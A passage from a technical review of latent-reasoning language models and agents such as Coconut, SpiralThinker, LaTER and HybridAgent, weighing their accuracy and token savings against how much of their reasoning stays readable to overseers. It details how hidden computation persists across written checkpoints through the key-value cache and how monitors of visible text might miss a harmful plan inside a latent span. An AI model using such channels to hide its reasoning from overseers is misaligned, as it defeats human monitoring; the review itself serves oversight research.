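| Coconut's schedule, no latent steps | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

On GSM8K, Coconut achieved two-thirds of the improvement that written reasoning brings while using a third of the tokens, counting its latent steps. Accuracy rose steadily as c increased from zero to one to two. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the version with no latent steps did nearly as well, so most of that improvement came from the training schedule.

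### SpiralThinker

Coconut's finished model gives its answer straight after the latent span, so a reader sees no reasoning at all. Piao and Park (2025), in *SpiralThinker*, kept about half of the written steps. They replaced every second step in their training solutions with a latent span, hiding the odd-numbered steps in some examples and the even-numbered ones in others. A span works like this:

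1. The software inserts N placeholders after the text, and the network runs once over everything.
2. A small adapter turns the network's final vectors at those N positions into new inputs, which replace the placeholders.
3. The network runs again with the new inputs. After K rounds, the model writes its next step in words.

The N vectors change together, so each span adds K passes to the hidden chain, regardless of N. Piao and Park set N and K in advance for each dataset, but the model learned when to open another span.

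Results were best with five or six vectors per span and three to five rounds. Rounds beyond that left accuracy flat or lowered it slightly. To improve accuracy much, the rounds needed a training signal that pushed the network's internal vectors at the end of each latent span toward those of a text-only model at the end of the matching written step. Repeated rounds raised GSM8K accuracy from 48.7% to 56.6% with this signal, but only from 45.5% to 45.7% without it.

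The same one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 62.0% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out every step. With SpiralThinker, its accuracy was about five points lower, but its text fell from 31 tokens to 14 and its forward passes from 31 to 23. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge, text fell by almost half and accuracy by less than a point, or two questions out of 229. On ProsQA, accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.4%, but the number of forward passes did not fall.

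The written steps can omit a fact the answer depends on. When asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, SpiralThinker generated a written step listing California, Oregon and Washington as part of the West Coast, went through another latent span, and answered no. The written steps didn't include the fact that Miami is in Florida. A reader can easily fill that gap, but would have more trouble inferring an agent's unwritten reason for opening a file.

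The written steps also don't end the hidden chain, because SpiralThinker's latent vectors stay in its context, where later spans can use them. On GSM8K the model used an average of 1.7 spans of five rounds each, so its hidden chain could reach about nine passes even though each span was limited to five.

### LaTER

In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model explore the problem in a single latent span, then check and work out the answer in written reasoning. They used Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and compared three ways of ending the span.

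The simplest way to limit a latent span is to set its length as a constant in the code. A fixed matrix converts each final vector into the next input vector, and after the set number of latent steps the model returns to writing text. This method needs no training.

The second way is a rule that the software applies while the model runs. After each latent step, the software calculates the model's probabilities for the next token, but doesn't feed a token back to the model. It ends the span if the probabilities are spread very widely over the vocabulary, or if the most likely token is one that normally closes a passage.

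In the third version, Qwen learned to end the span itself. Another model wrote a brief outline of the solution to each of about 70,000 problems. Li and colleagues gave each problem roughly half as many latent steps as its outline had tokens, usually around 40, and trained Qwen to write the closing marker after the last step.

They tested these versions on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition:

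| Version of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Tokens per problem, including latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 70.0% | 15,730 |
| Latent span of constant length, at its best (50–60 steps) | 63.3% | 10,000–12,000 |
| Latent span that a run-time rule ends | 73.3% | 10,661 |
| Written reasoning only, trained on the shortened solutions | 73.3% | 12,687 |
| Latent span that the trained model ends | 80.0% | 10,575 |

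With a constant length, accuracy rose up to 50 or 60 latent steps and then fell, and even the best setting did worse than ordinary reasoning. Li and colleagues explain that problems need different amounts of exploration, so one length is too short for some and too long for others.

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the run-time rule led to one more correct answer than ordinary reasoning did, and the trained model solved two more problems than its text-only counterpart. The savings in tokens are better supported than the gains in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the run-time rule raised Qwen's accuracy from 93.4% to 97.2% but lowered the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from 97.6% to 93.6%.

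Only the constant length sets the maximum that an overseer needs. The run-time rule has no maximum, and the trained model stops when it predicts that it should. A developer could easily add a maximum to either. How much this would hurt performance would depend on how many problems need a much longer span than usual, and Li and colleagues found that the right moment to stop varied greatly between problems.

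LaTER takes 50 latent steps and then writes about 10,000 tokens, so an overseer could read more than 99% of what it generates. The hidden chain is still long by current standards, because the model runs 51 forward passes to produce its first written token (the 50 latent steps and the pass that writes it), while an ordinary transformer runs only one per token.

### Geometric latent reasoning

Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, let the user choose the number of latent steps each time the model runs. They treat a written chain of thought as a path through the vectors that stand for words. Each token moves the path from one vector to the next, and a small added layer, g, learns to predict these moves from the network's final vector. Each latent step then works as follows:

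next input = current input + g(final vector)

After K such steps, the model starts writing. Kumar and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 10,000 written solutions and then varied K from 5 to 100 without further training.

On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter version needed about 2,000 tokens for a typical correct solution when it reasoned only in text. With 10 or 20 latent steps, it needed about 350 steps, including the latent ones. With a cap of 512 steps per response, the model solved over 40% of the problems at K = 10 and almost none in text alone, because the text-only responses hit the cap before reaching an answer. When Kumar and colleagues raised the cap to 4,096, text-only reasoning caught up and often scored higher.

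Accuracy fell when latent spans were very long (K = 80 or 100), which Kumar and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up because g learned only single moves. SpiralThinker and LaTER's constant-length version also got worse past a certain length, so a cap of a few dozen latent steps would have barely reduced the accuracy of any of these models. But none of these methods trained a model to stay accurate over long latent spans, and better training could make longer ones worthwhile.

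It also matters which steps are made latent. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) uses a geometric measure to choose which written steps to replace. This method and a version that chose steps at random both replaced about 48% of the reasoning, but the geometric method was more accurate and its output was 7.5% shorter.

It is unclear why ten latent steps can remove more than a thousand tokens of text. Kumar and colleagues think the latent steps do part of the reasoning. Their evidence is that the same trained model, run with no latent steps (K = 0), went back to writing about 1,000 tokens on a typical GSM8K problem, compared with fewer than 200 at K = 5 or 10. They also found that after the latent steps, the model's text often started partway through a solution.

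But their training scored the model's writing only on the answer text that follows the latent vectors. A few latent steps might therefore mainly signal the model to skip the long reasoning and write a short solution. *GeoLatent* (2026), a paper on reasoning about three-dimensional scenes, cites evidence that the gains from latent reasoning can come from boundary markers, formatting or attention patterns, and not only from the content of the vectors.

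### The same model with and without text checkpoints

Most comparisons of latent and written reasoning change the model's training as well as its access to text. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, came closest to changing only the text. They trained one small GPT-2 network to compress a sentence of reasoning into a vector and to expand the vector back into words. A second network reads the question and the vectors for the sentences so far, and predicts the vector for the next sentence. At run time, the system can use that prediction in two ways:

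- In decoded mode, the system writes the sentence out in words, compresses the words into a new vector, and passes that on.
- In latent mode, it passes the predicted vector straight to the next step.

Both modes use the same trained networks. In decoded mode, everything the next step receives comes from text, so the hidden chain ends at every sentence. This makes each sentence a text checkpoint, with a latent budget of one vector.

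Hwang and colleagues tested four kinds of sentence vector. A "semantic" vector only has to reproduce its own sentence. A "contextual" vector compresses the question and the earlier steps, and has to predict the next sentence. An "anchored" contextual vector also has to stay close to the semantic one. The fourth kind takes semantic vectors as input and outputs contextual ones. The tasks were ProsQA, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks). Each pair of figures gives the percentage of correct answers in decoded mode, then in latent mode.

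| Version | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Anchored contextual | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
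| Immediate answer | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

Decoding raised accuracy in eight of the sixteen pairs and lowered it in the other eight. The average gain was 1.9 points, mostly because latent mode did badly in three cases that involve semantic vectors. For the two purely contextual versions, which did best overall, decoding lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, with effects on single tasks ranging from a gain of 4.8 to a loss of 4.5. So for these small models, a checkpoint at every sentence caused almost no loss of accuracy on average.

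The exception is ProsQA, where latent mode won all four times, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Hwang and colleagues suggest that keeping several possible paths open helps on these puzzles, whereas writing a sentence commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues had seen something similar in Coconut. In one puzzle, the model gave its top choice for the next creature a probability of only 33% after the first latent step, then gave 87% to a creature on a different path after the second.

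When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors, accuracy fell less in decoded mode, because a slightly wrong vector often still decodes to the right sentence. For this reason, they suggest that future systems put text at critical points in the reasoning.

The clearest drawback was the extra computation. On Blocksworld, ordinary written reasoning took about 59 billion arithmetic operations per problem, latent mode 29 billion, and decoded mode 52 billion. The checkpoints therefore used up most of the computation saved by leaving out text.

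Two features of the experiment probably make checkpoints appear to reduce performance less than they would elsewhere. During training, the second network received vectors compressed from real sentences, which resemble its inputs in decoded mode. A network trained on its own predicted vectors might do better in latent mode. Each vector was also trained to represent one sentence written by a person or another model, so it probably held little that a sentence couldn't express, and writing it out lost little. A latent span trained only to produce correct answers might lose much more at a checkpoint.

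### Whether models use latent spans, and whether people can read them

A checkpoint matters only if the model does important reasoning in the latent spans. Coconut's ProsQA results cast doubt on whether it does, and later tests support that doubt. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that most methods had almost the same accuracy on ProsQA whatever the number of latent steps, even zero. On GSM8K, however, accuracy generally rose with more latent steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that on logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers with no latent reasoning.

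Hao and colleagues had reported that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA improved with each added latent step. The two findings may be compatible, because Coconut had to write out any steps it didn't do in latent mode, and its written steps contained more errors. A model that can answer directly avoids those errors.

Where models do need their latent steps, people can often recover the reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports decoding the expected solution for up to 65–93% of the problems a model answered correctly. A second method in the paper, which doesn't need to know the solution beforehand, found a verifiable reasoning trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a problem for overseers, who most need to read the reasoning when it departs from what they expected.

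Other methods produce latent steps that are harder to read. Kumar and colleagues tested geometric latent reasoning by looking up the ten words nearest to each latent vector and checking whether any of them appeared in the matching part of a written solution. That happened less than 0.3% of the time, even though they had designed the latent steps to follow the vectors of written words. The latent steps still seemed to make progress. On GSM8K problems that the model got right, its internal state at the last of ten steps most resembled a point 90% of the way through the written solution.

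Decoding can also produce fluent sentences that don't explain the answer. Hwang and colleagues' SentenceLens tool uses their decoder to turn hidden vectors into sentences. When a question asked why a hungry person would go fishing, the decoded steps described fishing as something people do for fun, which was one of the wrong options, but the model then chose "catching fish". When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded such decoded chains, they scored worst on soundness.

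These models learned latent reasoning from written solutions, often one step at a time, which probably makes their vectors easier to translate. The results provide little evidence about models that develop their own latent reasoning through reinforcement learning on long tasks.

### What these experiments leave open about agents

Small networks may gain more from latent steps than large ones. Coconut's six latent steps and the pass that writes its first answer token run through 84 layers of GPT-2 in total, fewer than one pass through a 100-layer frontier model. A larger network may therefore already do some of what a latent span adds to GPT-2 in a single forward pass. But a larger network can also do more in each latent step. Kumar and colleagues found shorter solutions and an advantage under tight caps in models of up to eight billion parameters, while Hwang and colleagues found that their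 larger models often fell further behind ordinary written reasoning.

The tasks also differ from an agent's work. A GSM8K problem includes all the information the model needs, takes a few steps and ends in one number, while an agent keeps receiving new information and has to decide what to look up next. The agent may return to a written subgoal hours later, and people or other agents may need to read it. Checkpoints could therefore be more useful to an agent than accuracy on word problems can show. A wrong hidden conclusion on GSM8K also makes only one answer wrong, while an agent may act on it many times before anyone notices.

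The hardest part of an agent's task may instead be a long plan with many alternatives, as in ProsQA, where latent mode kept a small but consistent lead. If that lead grew with the plan's length, a budget of one vector per sentence could substantially reduce performance. The experiments can't rule this out, because ProsQA solutions have at most six steps.

The researchers measured accuracy, length and compute use, but did not test models that had something to hide. A monitor that does well on arithmetic using SpiralThinker's remaining text might still miss a harmful plan whose key step falls inside a latent span. HybridAgent, which thinks in latent spans and writes out its tool calls, at least makes it possible to study this problem on tasks where a model has to act.

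## HybridAgent: hidden thinking with written actions

Coconut, SpiralThinker and LaTER answer a question and stop. Zou and colleagues at Stanford, Together AI, the University of Illinois and Meta built HybridAgent to do similar hidden computation while using tools. It can run Python code and search the web, and it writes every tool call in ordinary text so that the software can carry it out. The researchers made versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

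In one published example, a user has a gallon of honey and a gallon of mayonnaise, and asks how many cups of honey to remove before the honey weighs less than the mayonnaise. The agent writes down the goal, reasons in a latent span, writes that it needs the two densities, and searches for them. It then alternates between text and latent spans as it works out the masses and solves the inequality, and runs a short Python program that confirms the answer of six cups. An overseer can read the search query, the solved inequality, and the program. The latent spans contain intermediate steps, such as converting gallons and cups to milliliters.

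### The adapter and the switch between modes

A pretrained network expects its inputs to look like the vectors that stand for words, and its final vector h looks different. HybridAgent therefore doesn't feed h straight back, as Coconut does, but first passes it through a small adapter called HybridLink:

next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number. Because the formula adds h itself, the adapter only has to learn a correction to h. The adapter adds about 10 million parameters to the 4-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 88.2% of the MATH-500 competition problems when trained with the adapter and 71.4% when trained without it.

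The switch between modes works as follows:

1. In text mode, the agent draws tokens as any language model does. One token in its vocabulary is a marker that opens latent mode.
2. After the agent draws that marker, each pass produces a vector, which the adapter converts into the next input.
3. At every latent step, the software compares the adapter's output with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary and finds the closest one.
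4. If the closest token is the marker that closes latent mode, the agent returns to text.

The agent therefore chooses how often to enter latent mode and, within limits, how long to stay there.

### Supervised training in two passes

Zou and colleagues began with 54,000 written records of agents solving problems with tools. They used OpenAI language models to label routine steps as latent and keep tool calls and key decisions in text. They preferred to hide steps that the untrained Qwen model predicted confidently. Another language model then read only the visible parts and restored any step that a reader would need to follow the agent's decisions. As a result, the reasoning hidden at the start was the part that mattered least to an overseer.

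In the first of three training stages, the network learned the new format from ordinary text that contained the two markers. The researchers then froze the network and trained only the adapter to turn the network's final vector at each latent position into the vector for the next word in the original record. Each latent step therefore stands in for one token, unlike a latent step in Coconut, which replaces part of a longer written step.

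After these two stages, the network had still never received the adapter's output as input. During training it had read the correct word vectors, but in use it would read its own slightly inaccurate ones, and each error would affect the next step. Text-only models have a milder version of this problem, because even a wrong word is an input they have seen before. The third stage therefore runs the network twice on each record:

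- The first pass reads the original words, and the adapter predicts a vector for every latent position.
- The second pass reads the same record with those predictions in place of the hidden words. Training scores the text positions on whether the network predicts the right word, and the latent positions on how close the vectors are to those of the original words.

The 14-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of MATH-500 after the first stage, 73.8% after the second and 84.2% after the third. A model trained on the same records entirely in text solved 83.8%, so at this point hidden reasoning had not made the agent noticeably more accurate.

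### Reinforcement learning on the text positions

Reinforcement learning needs a probability for each choice that it rewards or discourages, and a latent step has none, because the network computes its vector without drawing anything at random. Zou and colleagues handle this by giving every latent step a probability of 1. The probability of a whole run is then the product over its text positions:

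π(run | question) = ∏ π(yₜ | question, everything before position t)

Here yₜ is the token the agent wrote at position t, and "everything before" includes the latent vectors. The adapter stays fixed during training. The software records the latent vectors from each run, feeds the same vectors back in, and recalculates only the probabilities of the written tokens.

This method directly credits the decision to enter latent mode, because the agent samples the opening marker as a token. The closing marker isn't sampled, so training changes the length of a span only indirectly, by changing the network. The latent vectors also receive no training signal, but the updated network produces different vectors in its next run.

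The reward combines credit for a correct answer, a penalty for invalid formatting, and a small bonus for using both tools. It does not favor either mode, yet during training the 14-billion-parameter agent moved more of its reasoning into latent mode while using tools more often. The reward did not protect the steps that the earlier check had kept visible for overseers. Training lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and a company that trained for much longer could see a larger shift.

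### Results on eleven benchmarks

The researchers compared HybridAgent with text-only agents they had trained on the same data. The strongest 8-billion-parameter text-only agent was trained with ARPO, a reinforcement learning method for agents that make several tool calls.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Text agent (ARPO), 8B | HybridAgent, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 37.1% | 39.2% |
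| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 41.5% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| MuSiQue | Questions that link several facts | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| GAIA | Everyday assistant tasks | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| WebWalker | Finding facts deep in websites | 32.0% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 8.8% | 14.4% |
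| SealQA (hard set) | Search with conflicting results | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| DeepSearchQA | Collecting complete lists from the web | 18.0% | 20.0% |

Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 10.4% over comparable text and latent agents. This figure is apparently relative, like their other percentages. The gains on mathematics were about two percentage points, less than the average margin of error they report for those tests (3.8 points). The 14-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern, gaining 0.8 to 2.5 points on mathematics and nine points on WebWalker. The researchers tested the smallest version on only four of the eleven benchmarks, where it beat ARPO by an average of two points.

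The larger gains on tool tasks may not all come from latent reasoning. When the researchers removed the tool-use bonus from the reward, the 8-billion-parameter agent's GAIA score fell from 43.7% to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's. They trained the text agents on the same data but don't say whether those agents received the bonus. The bonus can't explain the WebWalker gain, because HybridAgent still scored 41.0% there without it.

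The savings are large but somewhat uncertain. The agent used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens, even counting latent steps as tokens, and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. A latent step takes about as much compute as a written token, so the savings come from shorter runs. The estimated compute per question fell by a factor of 3.7 for the smallest model, but that estimate counts a full pass for every step, and the model took only about 35% fewer steps. The 3.7-fold and 35% reductions are consistent only if they come from different sets of questions.

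### What the latent steps contribute

The researchers altered the agent's latent vectors while it solved MATH-500 problems to find out whether it uses them. The last row of the table shows the best text-only agent they trained at each scale.

| Change to HybridAgent | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each vector with that of the nearest word | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Forbid latent mode | 80.4% | 78.8% |
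| Shuffle the vectors within each span | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| End every span after one step | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Use vectors from a different problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Separate agent trained only in text | 82.8% | 87.4% |

The agent depends on what its latent vectors contain, since replacing them with vectors from another problem cut its accuracy almost in half. Forbidding latent mode lowered the larger model's accuracy by 9.4 points, but a model of the same size trained to reason only in text was just 0.8 points less accurate than the agent with latent mode allowed. The smaller gap is the better estimate of how much accuracy the restriction would sacrifice, because a developer who wanted an all-text agent would train one.

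The same caution applies to limits on span length. Ending every span after one step hurt performance more than forbidding latent mode altogether, probably because the agent had learned to rely on longer spans and was left with unfinished ones. A cap added after training may look far more harmful than one in place from the beginning. Measuring the real effect would require training versions of HybridAgent under different caps, which nobody has done.

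The nearest-word test is the most informative for overseers. The software finds the word closest to each latent vector and feeds back that word's vector, scaled to the original length. This moves each vector by about 20% of its length on average and lowered scores by one to two points. Apart from the length, which is a single number, each latent step then passes on only a choice of word, much as in ordinary written reasoning. The replacement would take little extra computation, since the software already searches for the nearest token at every latent step to detect the closing marker.

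So HybridAgent keeps nearly all of its accuracy on MATH-500 without any long hidden chain. The researchers did not run this test on the tool tasks, where HybridAgent had its largest advantage over text agents.

### Reading latent steps as pseudo-text

Listing the nearest word for each latent step produces what the researchers call pseudo-text, which is often easy to follow. In an example about the physics of light, the agent identified the scientist behind Wien's displacement law, which relates temperature to color. The pseudo-text included the law and the need to check the scientist's field, but it also contained errors: "distance law" for the law's name, confusion between Wilhelm and William, and missing words in several places.

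Zou and colleagues measured readability on 200 questions in two ways. The first measure is how closely each vector points in the direction of some word, with the score of random vectors as the threshold for a readable span. The second is whether the pseudo-text shares more words with its own question than with other questions from the same test. A span can pass both measures by repeating words from the question, and neither shows whether the pseudo-text contains the reasoning that produced the next action. The nearest-word experiment is better evidence because it shows that the words were almost enough for the agent to continue.

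On 560 mathematics problems, HybridAgent's 8-billion-parameter version wrote an average of 302 tokens and took 170 latent steps, while the matching text agent wrote 596 tokens. The researchers also tested how much an overseer can learn from the written text alone by having monitors use it to predict whether the agent's answer was correct. A score of 1 means that a monitor always rates correct runs above wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance. At 8 billion parameters, the stronger monitor scored 0.961 on HybridAgent and 0.935 on the text agent. At 14 billion, the scores were 0.989 and 0.990.

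However, a monitor can judge a mathematical answer partly by solving the problem itself, and it cannot learn an agent's intentions that way. None of these tests gave the agent a reason to hide anything. The visible text was also informative partly because the training data kept the decisive steps in the text. An agent trained mainly with reinforcement learning might not keep them there.

Some people who need the pseudo-text may not have access to it. Zou and colleagues consider it an advantage that only the company running the model can read the latent steps, since competitors can't copy reasoning that never appears as text. The company could still monitor the full pseudo-text, but customers and outside auditors would see only the written part unless the company shared the rest.

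### Whether the design limits the hidden chain

In the main description of HybridAgent, the length of latent spans emerges from training and has no preset value. However, the technical appendix limits each span to between 16 and 256 latent steps. Each run is also limited to 4,096 text and latent steps combined, or 24,000 for difficult agent tasks. The software can enforce all of these limits exactly.

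But the limit of 256 applies to each span, and the agent's memory connects the spans. An ordinary agent's context consists of text, which the software can reprocess from the beginning. HybridAgent instead carries its entire key-value cache, including the entries for latent steps, from one turn to the next. Zou and colleagues prove that the agent continues exactly as if it had reprocessed its full history, including the latent vectors. This is an advantage for accuracy because nothing gets lost, but it also means that a written tool call doesn't interrupt the hidden chain.

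The NLS formula, Redwood Research's estimate of hidden serial depth, shows how much this matters. The calculations that follow are this reference's own arithmetic and not figures from the paper. For a network with 36 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens, one pass has a depth of

36 × (4 × 12 + 15 + 17) = 36 × 80 = 2,880

The shortest possible latent span takes 17 passes, including the one that writes the next token, so its depth is 17 × 2,880 = 48,960. This is almost three times the upper bound of 17,000 for current open models. The longest possible span takes 257 passes and has a depth of 740,160.

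Now suppose the agent takes 20 spans of 16 steps, with some text after each. What happens to the chain depends on what the software does with the cache at each of these text checkpoints:

| Treatment of the cache at each checkpoint | Longest hidden chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, as HybridAgent does | 321 passes | 924,480 |
| Delete the latent entries, keep the text entries | 321 passes | 924,480 |
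| Rebuild the cache from the written text alone | 17 passes | 48,960 |

Even after the software deletes the latent entries, hidden results can reach the next span through the cache entries for the written text. The network computed the entries for the word "search", for example, partly from the latent steps before it. This channel is narrower, but the longest possible chain of hidden computation is the same. To break the chain, the software has to discard all the entries and run the written words through the network again without the latent steps.

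The 8-billion-parameter agent averages 170 latent steps per mathematics problem. With the cache kept, this corresponds to 171 passes, or a depth of 492,480, about 29 times the upper bound for open models. An agent that spent nearly all of its 24,000 steps in latent mode could approach a depth of 69 million.

The length of the chain also depends on where the checkpoints are. In the published examples, the agent takes up to three latent spans between tool calls. If the software rebuilt the cache only at tool calls, three spans of the minimum length would form a chain of 49 passes, or 141,120. To limit the chain to one span, a developer has to rebuild the cache after the text that follows each span.

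The nearest-word version could set a tighter limit. If every latent step passes on only a word, the chain ends at every step and the depth falls back to 2,880. For this to work, the software would have to stop passing on each vector's length, and someone would have to decide whether the words count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues require that training never pass gradients through a readable point. HybridAgent's reinforcement learning meets this condition because it treats the recorded vectors as fixed, but it is unclear from the description whether the two-pass supervised stage does. A developer could also let each span run on full vectors and include its pseudo-text when rebuilding the cache. That would probably lose less accuracy than replacing every vector during the span, though it would still be uncertain whether the pseudo-text counts as readable.

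Zou and colleagues instead propose extending hidden computation. They suggest that future software manage an agent's context by editing cache entries directly, and that agents send each other their mix of text and vectors as messages. Either change would let hidden chains continue across agents as well as across turns.

### Passing only text between steps

The researchers did not test HybridAgent with its cache rebuilt from text. The best available evidence on how much this would hurt performance comes from models that reason in ordinary text and can carry only that text forward.

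In the strictest version, the text has to replace even the original question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to read a question and write a short chain of thought. The same model then had to answer from the chain of thought alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning. The reward was the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer over what an untrained copy of the model achieved with its own reasoning:

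reward = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | untrained model's reasoning)

Reinforcement learning might have taught the model to pack information into a private code. To discourage this, training also penalized the model for drifting from the way the original model wrote.

The researchers compared this model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, with one that could also see the question while answering:

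| Test | Sees only the reasoning | Sees the question too |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| ARC challenge (school science) | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The average loss is 3.6 points, but almost all of it comes from MMLU and GSM8K. The loss on MMLU might come from details of the question that didn't fit into the model's 150 tokens of reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had only 50 tokens for the ARC questions and lost nothing there. An agent could avoid some of the loss, because its software can put the user's original request back into the context at every checkpoint.

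The restriction made the model rely more on its written reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues deleted or scrambled parts of the text, accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points more than it did for the model that could see the question. Other language models, including the much weaker GPT-2, also found the reasoning more useful as training progressed, which suggests that it was in plain language and not a code. But the researchers claim only that the text is sufficient to produce the answer. The model could have worked out the answer while it read the question, then written a plausible explanation that played no part in finding it.

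Longer reasoning requires many such hand-offs. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced a training method called Delethink, which cuts a long chain of thought into chunks:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. The software clears the key-value cache and deletes all but the last 4,000 or so tokens. It also keeps the first hundred, because they may contain a plan.
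3. The software processes the question and the remaining text again from the beginning.
4. The model continues for up to about 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats until it answers or reaches the limit on the number of chunks.

This procedure would limit HybridAgent's hidden chain to one span. The model learns through reinforcement learning to write down what it will need later before each chunk ends, because everything else is lost.

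A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasoned in chunks for up to 24,000 tokens was at least as accurate as the same model trained to keep all 24,000 tokens in view, on competition mathematics and on science and programming questions. It also kept improving when the researchers let it reason for longer than it had in training, while the other model leveled off. Reprocessing the text at each boundary adds some computation, but shorter contexts save much more. For reasoning that averages around 95,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

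Larger models can already do some of this without special training. Aghajohari and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, performed well with the chunked procedure on crosswords and on science, programming and mathematics problems.

These results are only partly relevant to hybrid agents, because the models already reasoned in text and the hand-off removed only old text and its cached vectors. A hybrid agent would also lose anything it had worked out in latent steps and not written down. It might learn to write more at each checkpoint to compensate, which would help overseers but cancel out some of the tokens saved by latent reasoning. The amount of text carried over also matters, since 4,000 tokens can hold far more useful detail than a one-line subgoal.

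Some agents already restart from written notes to keep their contexts short. In *IterResearch* (2025), a web research agent begins each round with only the question, a report that it keeps updating, and the latest results. Without any training, this procedure raised existing frontier models' scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, by 12.7 to 19.2 points over agents that kept everything in context. *WebResearcher* (2025) compared a similar design with an agent trained on the same data that kept one growing context, and attributes the better results to the restarts. *MarkovSim* (2026), which runs computer simulations, resets the agent at set points in the work and rebuilds its context from structured notes on disk. It produced a result within the accepted range in 16 of 18 runs.

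Much of the benefit in these comparisons probably comes from removing clutter. Rebuilding a hybrid agent's cache from its complete written record would break the hidden chain in the same way, but wouldn't necessarily bring the same gains. It would, however, avoid the errors that summaries introduce. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that when software compresses an agent's history, it can silently erase constraints as well as facts. If a user tells an agent to leave the payroll files alone and a summary drops the instruction, the agent may open them without any hidden plan to do so.

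Notes can also stop matching the work they describe. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) addresses this by organizing the agent's context around the results of its work, which the agent can inspect directly when it continues. This raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 43.9% to 49.7% on a test of long computer tasks and from 49% to 56% on a web research test. In a hybrid agent, files containing these results would be a second way for information to cross a checkpoint, so the limit on hidden computation would hold only if the files contained ordinary documents, data or code, and not stored vectors.

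## Robots that write subgoals and compute movements in hidden states

Some robots already have the text-only hand-off that HybridAgent lacks. A planner looks at the camera images and writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". A controller then uses the subtask and the images to compute target positions for the robot's joints. The controller's computation is hidden, but the robot returns to ordinary language each time the planner writes a subtask.

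### Hi Robot and π0.5

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, helped develop both of the best-documented examples. Both start from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In the earlier system, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, used two separate networks that began as copies of the same three-billion-parameter model. The system works as follows:

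1. The planner receives the camera images and the user's request, and writes a command such as "pick up one slice of bread".
2. If the planner has also written a reply to the user, the software speaks it aloud and removes it from the command.
3. The controller receives the command, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and produces a short sequence of movements, called a chunk.
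4. The planner runs again after one second, or immediately if the user says something.

The robot therefore acts for at most one second before the planner's next command, although the planner may write the same command several times in a row. In the training data, a single skill usually lasted one to three seconds.

The planner passes only the command to the controller. Both networks see the camera images, so the command doesn't need to describe the scene. The controller never receives the user's request, so if someone asks for a sandwich and mentions a pickle allergy, the planner has to avoid telling the controller to pick up pickles. An overseer who reads the commands sees every instruction the controller gets.

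In π0.5, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, combined the two parts in one network, which runs first as the planner and then as the controller. They write the probability of a subtask s and a chunk of movements a as

π(s, a | o, r) = π(s | o, r) × π(a | o, s)

Here r is the user's request and o is what the robot observes. The request affects the choice of subtask but is missing from the last term, so it can influence the movements only through the subtask's words.

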